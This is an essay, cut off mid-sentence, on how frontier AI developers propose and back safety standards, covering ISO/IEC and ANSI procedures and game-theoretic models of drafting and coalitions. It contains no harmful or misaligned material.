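# Which AI developers propose and back safety standards, and why

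## What proposing and backing a standard involve

A standard is a written set of requirements that many parties agree to use, such as the dimensions of a screw thread, the format of a wireless signal or the tests a medical device must pass. A standards body is an organisation in which several parties agree on such requirements. Standards usually begin as voluntary documents, but many later acquire legal force. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in an essay written when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, described two ways this happens: legislators may cite an existing private standard in a law, or they may pass a law in general terms and leave standards bodies to fill in the detail, as the EU often does. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, therefore have a stake in who writes the safety standards for AI. Each can write a standard, support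 someone else's, start a new standards body or stay out.

The sponsor of a draft standard is the organisation that writes or submits it and bears the cost of promoting it. A backer only supports the draft, by vote, signature, staff or money. The cost of each role and who may take it on depend on the standards body's rules.

### One proposal at ISO and IEC

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards organisations, not companies. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO, ISO covers nearly every technology except electrotechnology, which IEC covers. The two run a joint subcommittee on AI. Since 5 October 2026 they have worked under a single rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1*. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that it would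 replace an older edition and three separate supplements.

Suppose a committee with 30 participating countries is considering a standard for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. These countries, called P-members in the rulebook, have committed to voting and contributing to meetings. Other countries may follow the work as observers.

Under the ISO/IEC (2026) rules, a committee may first register an immature idea as a preliminary item, which lapses after 24 months without progress. The formal process starts with a new work item proposal. The proposer justifies the work on a form, nominates a project leader and attaches a first draft or at least an outline. The committee's participating members (P-members) then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks.

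To pass, a proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, not counting abstentions or "no" votes without written reasons. Enough of the approving members must also promise to take part by naming experts. The minimum is four members in a committee of up to 16 P-members and five in a larger one. If six of the 30 countries abstain, 16 votes out of 24 carry the proposal, provided that five of those 16 countries also name experts. If all 24 voted in favour but only four named experts, the proposal would not pass, though the proposer could ask for a further four-week ballot to find the fifth. The technical management board, which oversees the committees, can accept fewer where the expertise exists in very few countries, an exception that could matter for frontier AI.

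A working group then writes the draft. When its members agree, the text normally goes to the whole committee for eight to 16 weeks of comment, and the committee's chair judges whether there is consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, with no "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide which objectors count as an important part. If they can't resolve an objection, they may record it and carry on, and the objector may appeal. If the chair is in doubt about consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the matter.

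At the enquiry stage, all national bodies, including those outside the committee, have 12 weeks to vote. The draft needs two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If P-members vote 18 to 6 in favour (75%) and ten outside countries vote 6 to 4 in favour, the draft fails because 10 of the 34 votes, or 29%, are negative. Even if only P-members vote, the quarter rule is stricter because it requires three-quarters of them to vote in favour, rather than two-thirds.

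A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise it may go to a final six-week vote under the same two tests. The project must reach this approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, or the central office cancels it. Getting a proposal onto the work programme therefore takes less agreement than publishing a standard.

ISO/IEC allow competing Technical Specifications and competing Publicly Available Specifications, so rival drafts do not have to merge. A Technical Specification is a lesser kind of document for subjects still under development, and a Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need. Neither may conflict with an existing International Standard. A committee can also adopt a document already published by an outside organisation as a Publicly Available Specification.

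### Who may propose, and under whose name

Companies cannot submit proposals at ISO or IEC. Proposals can come from national bodies, committees and their secretariats, the management board and its advisory groups, the chief executive, and outside organisations with category A liaison status. A non-profit association can obtain that status if it has members worldwide or across a broad region and two-thirds of the participating members (P-members) who vote accept it. An association of developers might therefore qualify, though a single developer could not. Industrial consortia can also apply for category C status, which lets them join one working group but not submit proposals.

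A company that wants to sponsor a draft therefore works through a national body. In the United States, for information technology, this is usually INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards. Many of its committees also serve as the advisory groups that develop the US position for ISO and IEC, according to INCITS's *Committees* page. The US advisory group on optics, for example, initiates and approves US proposals for new work, which ANSI then submits, according to the group's procedures, published by OEOSC. A company's engineers can draft a text and persuade the advisory group, but ISO receives the proposal as one from the United States.

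The same engineers may then join the international working group, where P-members appoint experts who act in a personal capacity. The ballot, however, lists countries. INCITS's group on digital product passports is open to US corporations and US branches of foreign companies, according to its *DPP Membership* page. If other countries have similar rules, one multinational can have staff in several delegations. Anyone who counts ISO proposals by proposer is counting countries, and could mistake one firm's campaign for a broad movement or miss it altogether.

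The European Commission initiates standards under the AI Act by sending the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC a request that names the legal provisions needing support. National delegations prepare the drafts, and national bodies vote on them (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*).

A US accredited committee is more open about what each participant wants. ANSI (2025) requires the organisations it accredits to admit any party with a direct and material interest, so a company can join, argue and vote in its own name. Interested parties can ask for each voting member's affiliation and interest category (producer, user and so on). The accredited organisation gives ANSI formal notice of each new project. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that INCITS also has a project on frontier AI risks. INCITS leaves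 final approval to an Executive Board that includes vendors, agencies, universities and consortia. In the procedures that INCITS (2021) adopted, the first milestone was approval of the project proposal and the fifth was the Board's approval of the finished text.

ANSI also limits how many seats any one interest can hold, with a stricter limit for safety. Under its historical criteria, no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on a body that deals with safety-related standards. For other standards, a category may hold anything short of a majority. This makes a large difference under the approval rule that ANSI offers as an example, which requires two-thirds of those voting. On a 30-seat safety body, producers could hold ten seats, and the other 20 members could pass a standard against them if everyone voted. A few absences or abstentions among those 20 would let the producers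 block it. On a 30-seat body for compatibility standards, producers could hold 15 seats, enough to block any standard but not to pass one alone.

Sponsors who found a consortium write its rules, and can allow only paying members, a steering group or themselves to propose standards. Antitrust law and trade law limit this freedom. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) report in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* that most standards bodies have adopted policies on openness, balance, consensus and appeals, but that the way they apply balance varies, "sometimes dramatically". Finding out who controls a consortium's agenda therefore requires reading its charter clause by clause.

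### Four decisions, not one

News reports tend to say that a company "supports" a standard, which can mean at least four things: founding a standards body, joining one, submitting a proposal or backing one.

Setting up a standards group is most demanding at ISO or IEC. A new technical committee needs approval from two-thirds of the national bodies that vote, and at least five of those in favour must intend to participate actively. Even then, the management board may give the work to an existing committee. Founders of a private consortium need only each other's consent, but they have to pay for staff and find members who will take the resulting standards seriously.

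A company that joins a standards committee gets access to its documents, a chance to be heard and often a vote, but it does not have to support any particular draft. It may join to slow down a draft it dislikes, so a membership list is poor evidence of which companies back which standards.

To submit a proposed standard, an organisation must have a draft or an outline ready, supply someone to lead the project and continue the work, which can take three years or more. It can do this in a body that others founded long ago. A founder may never submit anything because it wanted only a say in the rules.

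Backing a standard can mean approving it or helping to write it. At ISO and IEC, voting for a proposal takes a national body little effort, while providing an expert for several years takes a lot, and the acceptance rule requires both. Without the requirement for experts, a proposal could pass with the votes of members who approved of it in general but expected others to do the work. Private pledges often have no such requirement, so a developer that only signs looks the same in a press release as one that seconds a team of engineers.

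### Why safety standards are different

O'Keefe and colleagues remark that perhaps most standards serve interoperability or reduce information costs. A compatibility standard lets products from different makers work together. When a phone maker adopts the common charging plug, its customers can use other makers' chargers, and the benefit grows as more makers adopt it. Makers generally want a common plug, even if they may fight bitterly over whose it should be.

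A safety standard requires testing, safeguards or disclosure in order to reduce harm. The adopter pays for these, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Let *c* be the adopter's cost, *B* the total value of the harm avoided, and *s* the share of that value which the adopter itself enjoys. Let *p* stand for any private reward for complying, such as easier access to a market. A company that looks only to its own interest adopts when

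*sB* + *p* > *c*.

If adopting a standard costs a company 10 and produces a total benefit of 30, of which the company receives 20%, the company gains only 6. It therefore doesn't adopt the standard, even though the total benefit is three times the cost. If compliance also brings a private reward of 5, the company gains 11 and adopts. Leaving the cost to others is called free-riding, and companies can be tempted to do it when a standard is being written as well as when it has to be followed.

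When the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The provider then doesn't have to defend its own method "line by line", as Bisconti and Galisai put it. But they also warn that repeating a full evaluation each time a model changes can be prohibitively expensive.

These costs also fall unevenly. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a standard that demands complete control over all data. Such a rule would block legitimate work by the many providers that rely on third-party data or on open data with incomplete documentation, but it would barely affect a developer that owned its whole data pipeline. A company that already runs a certain test may pay a fifth of what its rival pays to comply, and it can profit from the rival's higher costs even if the test prevents little harm. Outsiders will struggle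 to tell this motive from public spirit, because both lead a company to propose stricter testing. O'Keefe and colleagues list industry capture among the drawbacks of private standard-setting, since industry employees are heavily represented in the bodies that set the standards.

Rival safety standards also often don't divide a market the way incompatible plugs do, since an AI developer can run both sets of tests. ANSI defines a conflict between standards as a case where implementing one rules out properly implementing the other, so a strict testing standard and a lax one need not conflict. ANSI does require a discussion if someone objects in time that a new project duplicates or conflicts with an existing standard or an announced candidate, but the outcome isn't binding unless the standards developer agrees to binding terms. Findings about rival compatibility standards, where the pressure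 to settle on one is strong, therefore may not apply to safety standards.

### Counting proposals

A plain count of drafts treats a text with one backer as the equal of a text with fifty. The effective number of proposals corrects for this. Write each proposal's share of total support as a fraction, so that the shares add up to one, square each share, add the squares and divide one by the result:

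*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²).

If three proposals have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the support, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.38, and *N*, the reciprocal of that sum, is about 2.6. Three proposals with equal support give exactly 3. If one of the three has 90% of the support and the others 5% each, *N* falls to about 1.2, which fits the impression that such a contest is nearly over. Economists use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration.

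Using the formula requires deciding what counts as support and what counts as a proposal. ISO and IEC ballots take one proposal at a time, and a country may approve several, so the shares have to come from something more limited, such as the experts each draft attracts. The definition of a proposal matters more. If twenty drafts before a committee each have 5% of the support, the effective number is 20, and the field looks scattered. But if twelve of the drafts come from one camp, a group of organisations backing the same overall approach, and eight come from a rival camp, the camps' shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the effective number is 1 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 1.9. The twelve drafts may cover different chapters of one scheme, or may be variants that their sponsors would willingly merge. In either case, the committee is choosing between two positions.

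## Models of how many organisations propose

Economists model decisions like these as entry games, in which each player chooses whether to spend the resources needed to take part, and the result depends on who else does. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Two entry games are useful for thinking about standards. In the volunteer's dilemma, every player wants a draft but would prefer that another player write it. In the citizen-candidate model, the players want different drafts, and one may go to the effort of writing its own to prevent a rival's from being adopted.

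### When any draft will do

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a situation in which one volunteer can supply a good that the whole group enjoys. Suppose that *n* developers would each gain *b* from a safety standard, whoever drafts it. Drafting costs *c*, which is less than *b*, and the developers decide whether to draft at the same time, without consulting each other.

A developer that drafts gets *b* − *c* whatever the others do. One that abstains gets *b* if somebody else drafts and nothing if nobody does. A developer should therefore draft if it expects all the others to abstain, and abstain if it expects another to draft.

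The game has *n* equilibria in which exactly one developer drafts. Each developer prefers the ones in which it isn't the drafter, and nothing in the rules picks between them. If the developers are alike and can't coordinate, the natural solution is for each to abstain with the same probability, *q*. A developer will leave its choice to chance only if both options pay equally well. The chance that all *n* − 1 others abstain is *q*^(*n* − 1), so this requires

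*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)).

Cancelling *b* and rearranging gives *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, and so

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

Nobody drafts if all *n* abstain, which happens with probability

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If drafting costs a quarter of what each developer gains from the standard, the results are as follows.

| Developers | Each abstains | Nobody drafts | Exactly one drafts | Two or more draft |
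|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6.3% | 37.5% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 71% | 17.7% | 36.6% | 45.7% |
| 10 | 86% | 21.4% | 35.7% | 42.9% |

As the number of developers grows, each becomes less likely to draft, by enough that the chance of no draft at all keeps rising towards *c*/*b*, here 25%. Duplicate drafts are still more common than no draft at every group size in the table. These duplicates are accidental, since two developers that discovered they had both started work would each be happy to drop out if the other carried on.

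A model can treat a company's decision about a standard as random even if the company doesn't decide by chance. Besley and Coate (1995), in *An Economic Model of Representative Democracy*, defend the same device in a model of elections. If each player's cost differs slightly from the others' and only that player knows it, each makes a definite choice that looks random from outside. For example, a developer may know that its policy team is too busy to draft anything, while its rivals can only guess.

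With five developers, raising the drafting cost *c* from a twentieth of *b* to half of *b* raises the chance of no draft from 2.4% to 42%. If all who volunteer split the cost equally, the chance of no draft with five developers and *c*/*b* at 0.25 falls from 17.7% to about 6%.

The prediction about group size has weaker support. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the claim that each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but typically not the claim that the group fails more often. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) shows how theory can fit these results. It assumes that players have some dislike of gambles whose odds they don't know. The chance of success may then fall with size in small groups, but larger groups are certain to succeed, with some players always volunteering and others never doing so. The volunteer's dilemma therefore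 gives good reason to expect each developer to be less likely to propose a standard as the field grows, but much less reason to expect that no standard will appear.

### When sponsors want different drafts

The volunteer's dilemma treats all drafts as equally good, but developers may care a great deal about how strict a standard is. Osborne and Slivinski (1996), in *A Model of Political Competition with Citizen-Candidates*, and Besley and Coate (1997) independently developed a model that allows for this. In both versions, any citizen can pay to run for office, and the winner carries out his or her preferred policy.

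Applied to standards, the model places organisations on a line from 0, no requirements at all, to 1, the strictest standard anyone wants. Each organisation has a preferred level of stringency and loses one unit of welfare for each unit of distance between that level and the winning draft. Any organisation may submit a draft at its own preferred level, which reduces its welfare by *c*. Every organisation then votes for the draft closest to its preferred level, and the draft with the most votes wins. Ties are broken at random.

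The winning sponsor also receives a private gain, which Osborne and Slivinski call *b*. Unlike the *b* in the volunteer's dilemma, this gain goes only to the winner, on top of the satisfaction of getting the stringency it wanted. For a developer, the gain might be prestige, or a head start because everyone now uses its tests.

The first case is a single draft at the median, the level with half of the organisations on either side. A rival draft anywhere else would lose. A second draft at the median would tie, which would leave stringency unchanged and give its sponsor an expected private gain of *b*/2 at a cost of *c*. If *b* ≤ 2*c*, the gain doesn't exceed the cost, so the first draft can stand alone.

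A single draft away from the median is more open to challenge. If it lies a distance *d* below the median, any organisation between it and the point *d* above the median could beat it. The organisation with the most to gain from entering is just inside the upper end of that range, almost 2*d* from the draft, and would gain nearly *b* − *c* + 2*d*. The draft therefore stays unopposed only if *d* ≤ (*c* − *b*)/2, which requires the private gain *b* to be smaller than the cost of drafting *c*.

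Now suppose there are two drafts, a distance *ε* below and above the median. They have to be equally far from it, because otherwise the nearer one would win and the other sponsor would save its money. Each wins half the time, so each sponsor expects *b*/2 − *c* − *ε*. If it withdrew, the rival would win for certain and it would get −2*ε*. Both therefore stay in when

*ε* ≥ *c* − *b*/2.

The two drafts can't be too far apart either, because a third organisation could then win with a draft between them. Suppose preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the median is 0.5. A third draft at the median would attract everyone between its midpoints with the two rival drafts, a share of *ε*, and leave (1 − *ε*)/2 to each rival. It wins if *ε* is greater than one third. A third draft elsewhere between the rivals would attract the same share but leave one of them with more, so the median is the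 best position for it.

With *b* = *c* = 0.2, each draft must lie at least 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from the median. The laxer draft can be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.4, and the stricter one is its mirror image, between 0.6 and about 0.83. (If the two drafts are exactly one third from the median, a third draft in the middle would only tie, and in this case a tie isn't worth the cost.) Besley and Coate assume a finite number of voters and no private gain, and they also find that with many evenly spread voters the upper candidate can be no higher than 5/6.

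A single draft at 0.5 is also an equilibrium with these numbers, because *b* is below 2*c*. The model therefore doesn't determine whether one proposal or two will appear. Organisations with identical preferences and costs could produce either outcome, depending on what each expects the others to do.

Both rivals would do better if they withdrew and someone else submitted a median draft. Each would then get −*ε*, instead of the −0.1 − *ε* it expects from competing. But neither can withdraw alone without handing the standard to the other. The contest also leaves the other organisations worse off. The average distance between what an organisation wants and what it gets is 0.25 under a median draft and 0.25 + *ε*² when either rival wins, so it can reach 0.36.

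A larger private gain allows more drafts. If *c* stays at 0.2 and *b* rises above 0.4, a lone draft no longer survives because a copy of it would be worth submitting. Osborne and Slivinski show that three or more drafts require *b* to be at least 3*c*, or 0.6 here, so there are always exactly two when *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6. The number of organisations has no such direct effect, but it does matter whether any of them hold a position that a viable draft has to take.

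With only a handful of frontier developers, there may be none that prefers what the median voter wants. Suppose that the voters are still spread evenly, but the only two organisations able to write a draft prefer 0.3 and 0.6. The one at 0.6 is nearer the median and would win a vote between them, so the other has no reason to propose. The only draft is then somewhat stricter than the median voter wants.

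### Too few drafts or too many

The models predict opposite failures because they differ in how much a second draft is worth to its sponsor. In the volunteer's dilemma, it is worth nothing because the first draft has already delivered the benefit, so everyone may wait for someone else to propose. In the citizen-candidate model, a second draft can block a standard its sponsor dislikes and also bring the sponsor a private gain. Two drafts can therefore persist even when both sponsors would prefer a compromise.

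Osborne and Slivinski also rule out the first failure by assumption. If nobody runs, everyone in their model receives a payoff of minus infinity, so somebody always runs. This assumption makes sense for an election, which has to fill an office, but the AI industry can carry on without a given standard. Besley and Coate instead let a default policy take effect when nobody runs. In their one-dimensional example, the default is 0, and a lone candidate will run only if the distance between its preferred policy and 0 exceeds the cost of running.

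With that change, the volunteer's dilemma reappears in the citizen-candidate model. Suppose five developers all prefer a stringency of 0.5, having no standard counts as a stringency of 0, drafting costs 0.2 and there is no private gain. Each developer gains 0.5 if any of them drafts, so *c*/*b* in the volunteer's formula is 0.4, and the chance that nobody drafts is 32%. If the sponsor of the winning text also collects a private gain of 0.2, that chance drops to about 13%. Private gain therefore makes it less likely that nobody drafts, but it worsens the other failure once developers disagree about stringency.

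Which danger is greater depends on several features of a safety standard, including how much of its benefit the whole industry shares. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one AI developer's carelessness could devastate the entire industry, and that this creates a free-rider problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists standard-setting among the ways developers could coordinate. The benefits it names, such as a higher safety baseline and results that outsiders can compare and audit, would also reach developers that drafted nothing. A common format for reporting incidents would probably benefit the whole industry in the same way. Most developers could accept any sensible version, and the main risk is that nobody writes one.

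By contrast, a standard that sets thresholds can cost some developers more than others, as with Bisconti and Galisai's data-control rule. A developer that already meets it then has a private reason to propose it, and one that doesn't has a reason to propose something milder. Even so, the two will propose rival standards only if they disagree by enough to justify the expense. With *b* = *c* = 0.2, no two developers will do so if every potential sponsor is within 0.1 of the median.

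A developer also has little reason to draft a standard that it expects others to break. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on game theory, includes one in which two AI companies negotiate an informal joint standard against misuse. Each does best if it quietly loosens its safeguards while the other enforces them, and worst if the roles are reversed. If five developers in the volunteer's dilemma see a 40% chance that developers will comply with the standard, and think it is worthless otherwise, *c*/*b* rises from 0.25 to 0.625 and the chance that nobody drafts it rises from 18% to 56%. If they put the chance of compliance below 25%, drafting isn't worthwhile for any of them.

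An outside request can break the deadlock by settling which organisation should start. The European Commission does this when it asks CEN and CENELEC for standards under the AI Act, though each company may still leave the writing to other companies' experts.

### Where the assumptions fail

The rivals in the citizen-candidate model depend on plurality voting, in which the draft with the most votes wins even without a majority. Osborne and Slivinski also consider a runoff, in which the top two drafts go to a second round, and find that drafts then cluster. With *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, plurality voting produces two different drafts. A runoff also allows two identical drafts at the median, because a challenger slightly to one side may reach the second round but will lose it. In the evenly spread case, the furthest that two rivals can be from the median falls from a third under plurality voting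 to a quarter under a runoff.

Evidence from elections suggests that the voting rule affects how many candidates run. In Democratic primaries for US state governor between 1950 and 1982, more than a quarter of the plurality contests had only one candidate. Of the contests with a runoff, fewer than 4% had only one candidate, and more than a quarter had more than seven.

ISO and IEC use neither system. Their members vote on one proposal at a time, so the alternative to a draft is often no standard rather than a rival. Suppose voters are again spread evenly and each approves any draft it prefers to having no standard, which counts as a stringency of 0. A draft at level *x* then wins the approval of everyone above *x*/2, so one at 0.4 gets 80% and one at 0.6 gets 70%. Both get enough votes to start work, but the stricter draft would fail at the enquiry stage, where at most a quarter of the votes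 can be negative. The strictest draft that can pass is at 0.5. Two drafts equally far from the middle no longer get equal support, which is what kept two rivals in the race before.

The model also assumes that a sponsor can propose only what it prefers. Besley and Coate justify this by arguing that a politician's promise to do something else in office wouldn't be credible. The assumption fits standards poorly, because members vote on a written draft, which a working group can amend first. A developer that prefers 0.7 can submit a draft at 0.55 and be held to it. I expect this freedom to remove many of the needless rivals the model allows, though a later attempt to tighten the standard could bring some back.

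Equal costs are another simplification. When costs differ in the volunteer's dilemma, the developer with the lower cost can be less likely to draft. Suppose drafting costs one developer a tenth of its benefit and another four-tenths. Each is willing to leave its choice to chance only if the other's probability of abstaining equals its own cost-to-benefit ratio, so the lower-cost developer abstains 40% of the time and the higher-cost one only 10%. That pattern seems unlikely in practice. It is more natural to guess that everyone looks to the lowest-cost developer, although Myatt and Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that the long-run volunteer may be a relatively high-cost player when players revise their choices repeatedly and occasionally make mistakes. A developer with a large policy staff therefore won't necessarily be the one that drafts.

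Safety standards also differ in ways other than strictness. Besley and Coate add a yes-or-no issue to the line, which in a safety standard could be a duty to publish incident reports. In their model, between a third and a half of the voters want it, and they care about it more than about the difference between the loosest and strictest standards. The majority opposes it only mildly. No single policy can then beat every other in a head-to-head vote, and in some equilibria two rival candidates both support the duty. Two competing drafts could thus share a clause that most members would rather leave out, and counting the drafts would not reveal this.

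In another of their examples, people do not always prefer the policy closer to their ideal. The example is about public services, but the same preferences could arise over safety. Suppose the largest group of developers, which is not a majority, wants a strict standard and thinks a weak one is worse than none because it gives false assurance. A second group wants a weak standard but would accept a strict one rather than have none. A third wants no standard, with a weak one as its second choice. In the equilibrium Besley and Coate describe, when the burden of entering is small, the weak standard wins almost every time, even though it is the largest group's last choice. The third group rarely enters, because a three-way vote would go to the strict standard, which it likes least.

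Both models also have everyone decide at once, but real sponsors can wait to see who moves first. The delay between rival proposals can also affect the result.

### Formal models of AI developers

Preprints up to November 2026 appear to contain no formal model of an AI developer's decision to propose a safety standard, though economics journals may contain one. The nearest models either take safety rules as given or include none. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a regulator sets minimum safety levels, and companies choose their investments within them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a fixed rate.

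These models can still help estimate what a standard would be worth to a potential sponsor. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a private return on safety. Companies that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for access to a safer model. If a standard made that safety easier for customers to recognise, its sponsor might recover part of the drafting cost, but every other provider that complied might also be able to charge more. This kind of return raises the shared benefit in the volunteer's dilemma without giving anyone a special reason to go first.

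*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories racing under a common risk of catastrophe. In the model, a rule that makes every laboratory devote 25% of its effort to safety also leads them to race faster. The share of effort they put into research rises from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows, which offsets part of the gain in safety. A developer that foresaw this response would value the standard less and be less willing to pay for drafting it.

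## Models of who joins with whom

In the entry models, each organisation drafts or votes alone. Real organisations often form alliances first, and a sponsor's chances depend on who joins it. Economists explain these alliances in several ways. Firms may look for strong partners while avoiding their closest competitors. They may stay out because they can benefit from other firms' work without contributing. Members may also profit by keeping a firm out, or by binding it to rules that cost it more than they cost the members.

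### Large alliances and close rivals

Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues (1995), in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, applied landscape theory to firms choosing between rival standards. According to Belleflamme (1998), in *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms*, they assumed that a firm prefers a large alliance, which is more likely to establish its standard. They also assumed that a firm prefers to avoid allying with rivals, especially close ones, so that it keeps more of the benefit for itself.

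Let *S* be the combined size of an alliance's members, *D* the combined size of those that are a firm's distant rivals, and *C* the combined size of those that are its close rivals. The value to the firm of joining is

*U* = *S* − *αD* − (*α* + *β*)*C*,

where *α* is the penalty for allying with any rival and *β* is the extra penalty for a close one. A configuration is stable if no single firm would gain by switching sides, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

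Suppose four AI developers have sizes 5, 4, 3 and 2. The two largest sell mainly to businesses and the two smallest sell mainly to consumers, so the developers in each pair are close rivals. All other pairs are distant rivals. If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 1.5, a distant rival adds half its size to the value of an alliance, and a close rival subtracts its full size.

The two largest developers won't stay together, because the one of size 5 loses 4 from its partner's presence and would gain 2.5 by joining the two smaller developers. Only two of the eight ways to divide four developers between two camps, counting the one that leaves a camp empty, are stable, and both separate the close rivals. In these two, the largest developer joins either the third-largest or the smallest, and the remaining two form the other camp.

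Each pair of allies can be scored by multiplying their sizes together, then multiplying the result by +0.5 if they are distant rivals or −1 if they are close ones. Any switch that benefits the firm making it raises the sum of these scores, so firms can't return to an earlier arrangement and switching eventually stops. The sum is 11.5 in the first stable arrangement and 11 in the second. Firms can get stuck at 11 even though 11.5 is possible, so which camps form can depend on where the firms started.

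The theory's test case was the split over UNIX, an operating system that computer makers sold in incompatible versions. In 1988 AT&T and Sun led one camp, while IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard helped to found the other. Axelrod and colleagues modelled the choices of nine firms, and one of the model's stable configurations placed eight of them in the camp they actually joined. Nine firms can divide between two camps in 256 ways, ten of which place at least eight firms correctly, so a random guess would do as well about 4% of the time. If a model has two stable configurations, as in the four-developer example, the fair comparison is with two random guesses, and the chance that at least one does as well is nearly 8%.

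That is respectable for a model with so few ingredients, but it is one case, and the researchers already knew the outcome when they judged which firms were close rivals. They also limited the number of alliances to two, arguing in a passage Belleflamme quotes that each additional design lowers the chance that any one of them will succeed, though they acknowledge that more than two alliances sometimes form. Landscape theory therefore predicts who joins each alliance better than how many alliances form. It implies that a single alliance can be stable if rivalry is weak. When *α* + *β* is below 1, even a close rival adds to an alliance's value, so no firm would leave an alliance of everyone to stand alone.

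Developers are probably less drawn to large groups when choosing safety standards, because they can run two sets of tests. Size would attract them again if regulators or large customers treated the most widely backed standard as the norm. Rivalry may matter more, particularly in a group whose members have to show one another their incident reports or the weaknesses of their models.

### Agreements that outsiders enjoy for free

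Landscape theory assumes that a firm has to join an alliance to benefit from it, but firms can often free-ride on others' compliance with a safety standard.

Cartels have a similar problem, because members hold back production to keep the price high while outsiders can sell as much as they like at that price. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) found that outsiders get a disproportionate share of the gains. It also showed that when a finite number of firms have the same costs, there is always a stable cartel, which no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that treaties no third party can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource.

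Suppose each firm that complies with a safety standard loses 1 and gives every firm, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. No firm would comply alone, because it would lose more than it gained. But firms may sign an agreement whose members do whatever is best for them jointly. With *k* members, each member's compliance is worth 0.3*k* to the group, so the members comply only if 0.3*k* exceeds 1. The agreement therefore needs at least four members, who would gain 1.2 from each member's compliance, while three would gain only 0.9 and would not comply.

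With four members, each receives 1.2, loses 1 by complying and is left with 0.2. If one leaves, the other three stop complying and everyone gets nothing, so no member leaves. With five members, each is left with 0.5, but a member that leaves gets 1.2 without complying because the other four still comply, so it leaves. Outsiders won't join a group of four because joining would reduce their payoff from 1.2 to 0.5. The stable group therefore has four members in any industry with five or more firms.

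In general, the stable number is the smallest whole number larger than the cost of compliance divided by the benefit compliance gives each firm. The table below shows this for ten firms and a compliance cost of 1.

| Benefit to each firm from one firm's compliance | Firms that comply | Total net gain | Total net gain if all ten complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
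| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

When compliance is more valuable, fewer firms are needed to make an agreement worthwhile, so more firms can leave compliance to others. Agreements therefore attract most of the industry only when compliance brings little benefit.

Real treaties are larger than this. The average environmental agreement includes 25 countries, and more than three-quarters include more than five, according to Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that the consensus on small coalitions rests on examples with particular formulas for costs and benefits. The example above has the same weakness, since it assumes that each additional complier adds the same cost and benefit as the last.

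Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, compares the pessimistic thesis with an optimistic one, inspired by cooperative game theory, in which all the parties can form a stable agreement. Whether it is stable depends largely on what the other members do when one leaves. Suppose ten firms comply and each is left with 2. If the agreement would collapse when any member left, nobody would leave, because a leaver would end up with nothing. But the nine others would still be left with 1.7 each if they carried on, so their threat to give up isn't very believable. A written threshold can make it more believable. If the standard binds nobody until eight firms have signed, and lapses if the number falls below eight, each of the eight has a reason to stay.

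A modest private reward for complying can reduce the number of firms that comply, while a slightly larger one brings in the whole industry. If compliance brings each firm a reward of 0.5, perhaps through easier access to customers, the net cost falls to 0.5 and two firms are enough to make an agreement worthwhile. The stable number of complying firms then drops from four to two. Once the reward exceeds 0.7, however, each firm complies whatever the others do.

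Models of this kind usually allow only one agreement, but the example allows more. Among ten firms, two groups of four could each adopt the same standard. Each member would net 1.4, while a member that quit would cause its own group to collapse and get 1.2 from the other. Both groups are therefore stable, and the remaining two firms benefit from both. *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions* (Van Wegberg, 2003) describes a similar arrangement in information technology, where some standards coalitions compete and others cooperate. The members of two AI safety bodies might agree entirely on what the standard should require, so the bodies wouldn't necessarily be rivals.

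### Associations that keep firms out

In the free-riding model, members want more firms to join, but members of other associations may prefer to keep firms out because the association gives them an advantage over competitors. Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, studied firms that form associations to reduce their costs, for example by adopting common standards, and then compete in the same market. He found that the associations that form are unequal in size and inefficient.

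Belleflamme restates the model in a form that makes the conflict easy to calculate. Suppose that each additional member reduces the unit cost of everyone in an association by the same amount. If there are *n* identical firms, the profit of a firm in an association of size *a* rises with the score

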